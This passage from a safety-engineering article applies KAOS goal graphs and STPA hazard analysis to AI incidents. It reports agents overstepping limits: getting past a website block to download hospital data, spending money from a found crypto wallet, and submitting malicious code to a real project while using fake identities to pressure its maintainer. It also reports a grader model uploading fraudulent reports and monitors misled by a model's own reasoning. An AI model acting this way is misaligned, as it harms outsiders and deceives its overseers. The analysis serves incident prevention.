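| The agency's security team finds the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
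| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | Four days |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | About 19 September | About four days |

The conduct goal failed on 19 June, and the monitoring goal failed for the next several weeks. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, too late to stop the agent.

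The incident response goal then failed in a way that analysts could have foreseen. The worked graph required a report to the authorities within a set time, but it had no separate goal for telling the organisation whose system an agent had entered. That goal might be:

BreachDocumented ⇒ ◊≤d OperatorInformed

Refining the goal through a milestone requires OpenAI's security team to send a notice and the affected agency to read it. The agency's part is an expectation that OpenAI can't enforce. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia kept for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message that day. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's meeting scheduler depended on a similar assumption, that everybody reads their email. One way to restore the goal is to telephone the agency if it hasn't replied within a day.

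OpenAI recognised the gap, saying it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing such cases.

A reporting rule would not have changed how the agent interpreted its task. In two other cases that Forlini describes, the agents wrote down doubts about their actions but went ahead anyway. One repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, then downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and questioned whether it had permission to use the money. It concluded that funds in a publicly exposed wallet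 were "effectively abandoned" and made a payment. An analyst could list "the agent spends money it finds" as an obstacle, but the next agent might justify some other action that the analyst hadn't listed.

The hospital data case also involved the training signal goal, which is that no unauthorised action should earn a reward. An automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag the misconduct. In another case on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. A developer that makes one learned model responsible for checking another therefore needs a conduct goal for the checker too.

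OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved how it grades alignment, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. The block prevents the obstacle in those settings, and the monitoring should help OpenAI find any remaining obstacles sooner. Better grading is meant to make the behaviour less frequent, but OpenAI would have to measure whether it does.

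### An attack on a real software project

In July, AISI tested how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. To measure their full abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and found no evidence of real-world harm. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in ten of its 122 runs.

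Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the 43 with Mythos 5, or 21%. This percentage is a poor estimate of how often a single agent would misbehave because the runs were not independent: one agent had left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The permissions goal placed few limits on the agents, because AISI had granted open internet access and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. Previously, it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Safety therefore depended mostly on the conduct goal, which failed. The actions began on 25 July, and the monitoring goal also failed because nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

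AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In a goal graph, the judgement would be a domain hypothesis with a condition for reviewing it, such as a large rise in hacking ability. AISI also found that it had set up some tasks incorrectly, so that the agent believed no solution existed within the rules. An analyst could have listed these setup errors as an obstacle too, but they don't fully explain the rule-breaking, because the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

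AISI is now restricting network access, introducing live monitoring and checking that tasks have a legitimate solution. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic made the same transfer of responsibility when it disconnected its evaluations.

### Failures that a fuller graph would expose

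An analyst who already knows how an incident ended can easily add the missing goal, as van Lamsweerde and Letier could after the London ambulance failures. It is more useful to compare the gaps that ordinary KAOS questions would probably have revealed with the failures that could still have happened even if someone had listed them.

| Failure | What a fuller graph would change |
|---|---|
| The Australian agency found OpenAI's warning 84 days after the breach | The goal of informing it would have a deadline and a responsible team |
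| Nobody watched AISI's runs live | The monitoring goal would visibly lack a KAOS agent |
| AISI relied on a risk judgement made for weaker models | The judgement would be a hypothesis with a condition for review |
| Some tasks had no solution that the agent could see within the rules | Someone would have to check each task before the run |
| An agent treated a research request as permission to get past a block | The conduct goal would still depend on an assumption about the model |
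| An agent's reasoning raised ethical doubts, but it carried on | The same assumption would remain |

The first four failures are organisational, and an organisation can respond by assigning a team, setting a deadline or reviewing a decision. The last two come from the learned model's behaviour, which no team can guarantee.

### Hazards as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a different picture of an accident. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it on the principle that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps:

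1. Define the losses that people want to avoid, the system states that could lead to them (hazards), and the constraints that would prevent those states.
2. Draw the control structure. Each controller sends commands to something below it, called the controlled process, and receives feedback from it. A controller may be a device, a person or an organisation.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
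4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might not have the right effect.

Many loss scenarios involve the controller's process model, meaning its picture of the process it controls, not a trained model. For the Airbus at Warsaw, an STPA analyst would treat the false assumption about turning wheels as a wrong process model caused by misleading feedback, and would ask which other signal could correct it.

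### The AISI test as a set of control loops

For AISI's test, the loss is harm to people outside the exercise, and the hazard is an agent acting on their systems. AISI controls the agent by approving its internet access, setting its task and stopping a run. The agent in turn controls what it sends to the outside world. The unsafe control actions include:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Type | Loss scenario |
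|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, approving access | Grants open internet access to a model able to attack real people | Given in the wrong circumstances | Rising capabilities didn't prompt a new risk judgement |
| AISI, setting the task | Doesn't rule out action against outsiders | Not given | Staff expected alignment training to make the instruction unnecessary |
| AISI, stopping runs | Ends the runs up to three days after the first unsanctioned action | Too late | Staff had no live feedback on the agents' actions |
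| AI agent | Submits malicious code to a real project | Given in the wrong circumstances | The agent treats the maintainer as part of the simulation |

The first three rows cover much the same gaps as the goal graph but explain them differently. A KAOS analyst would look for a missing goal or owner, while an STPA analyst would trace the flow of information and ask how the people who approve internet access find out that models have become more dangerous. KAOS can record which variables each agent monitors and controls, so an analyst could draw the same control loop. But goal refinement doesn't require anyone to look for that loop, and the goal graph itself cannot contain cycles.

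STPA also draws attention to where feedback comes from. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's faulty reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged the misconduct, because the model's reasoning would have justified it. A safer control structure would include feedback that doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself, such as the network traffic that triggered AISI's own alert.

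The last row of the table suggests that a simple repair could be to give the agent better information about the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in simulation. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, they edited the summary it used to keep track of its work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation directly.

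After about four additions, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and outside the rules. After 16, the model still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

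A wrong process model therefore can't be the whole explanation. The remaining fault lies in how the controller chooses its actions, which STPA calls the control algorithm. Engineers can read a braking system's algorithm, and investigators can interview a pilot. The equivalent of an interview with Mythos 5 produced the right answer but failed to predict what the model did. Neither STPA nor KAOS provides a way to derive a learned model's behavior from its training.

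The experiment is limited evidence. The researchers simulated every reply from the internet, and a developer would normally put a ban on attacks in the instructions rather than in a working summary. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models.

### Using STPA and KAOS together

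Researchers have begun to apply STPA to software with learned components. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose using language models to automate parts of the analysis, with people overseeing the critical steps, because doing it in full takes a lot of time and expertise. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to find hazards in an AI agent's work and derive safety requirements, then turns these requirements into enforceable rules on which data may flow where and in what order the agent may use its tools. This step closely resembles operationalisation in KAOS. Both papers propose methods, so they offer little evidence on how many real incidents STPA would prevent.

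STPA also has limits. It has no equivalent of the completeness test for an AND-refinement, and it doesn't estimate how likely a loss is. Its results depend on the control structure that the analysts draw. If they had drawn each of AISI's runs separately, they would have missed that agents left accounts and messages for later agents. A long list of unsafe control actions doesn't show which legal duty each action threatens.

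A developer could use STPA to search for obstacles and KAOS to decide what to do about them. Take the finding that AISI stopped its runs too late. As a goal, it becomes:

OutOfScopeAction ⇒ ◊≤d RunStopped

An analyst would then apply Letier and van Lamsweerde's conditions for assigning a goal. In July, nobody at AISI could have realised this goal, because nobody could observe the agents' actions as they happened. Live monitoring solves that problem for actions the monitor recognises. The deadline, d, still depends on the harm. Stopping a run within a minute would be soon enough for a suspicious code change, which a maintainer could still ignore, but too late for an irreversible payment, which the monitor would have to block before it went through.
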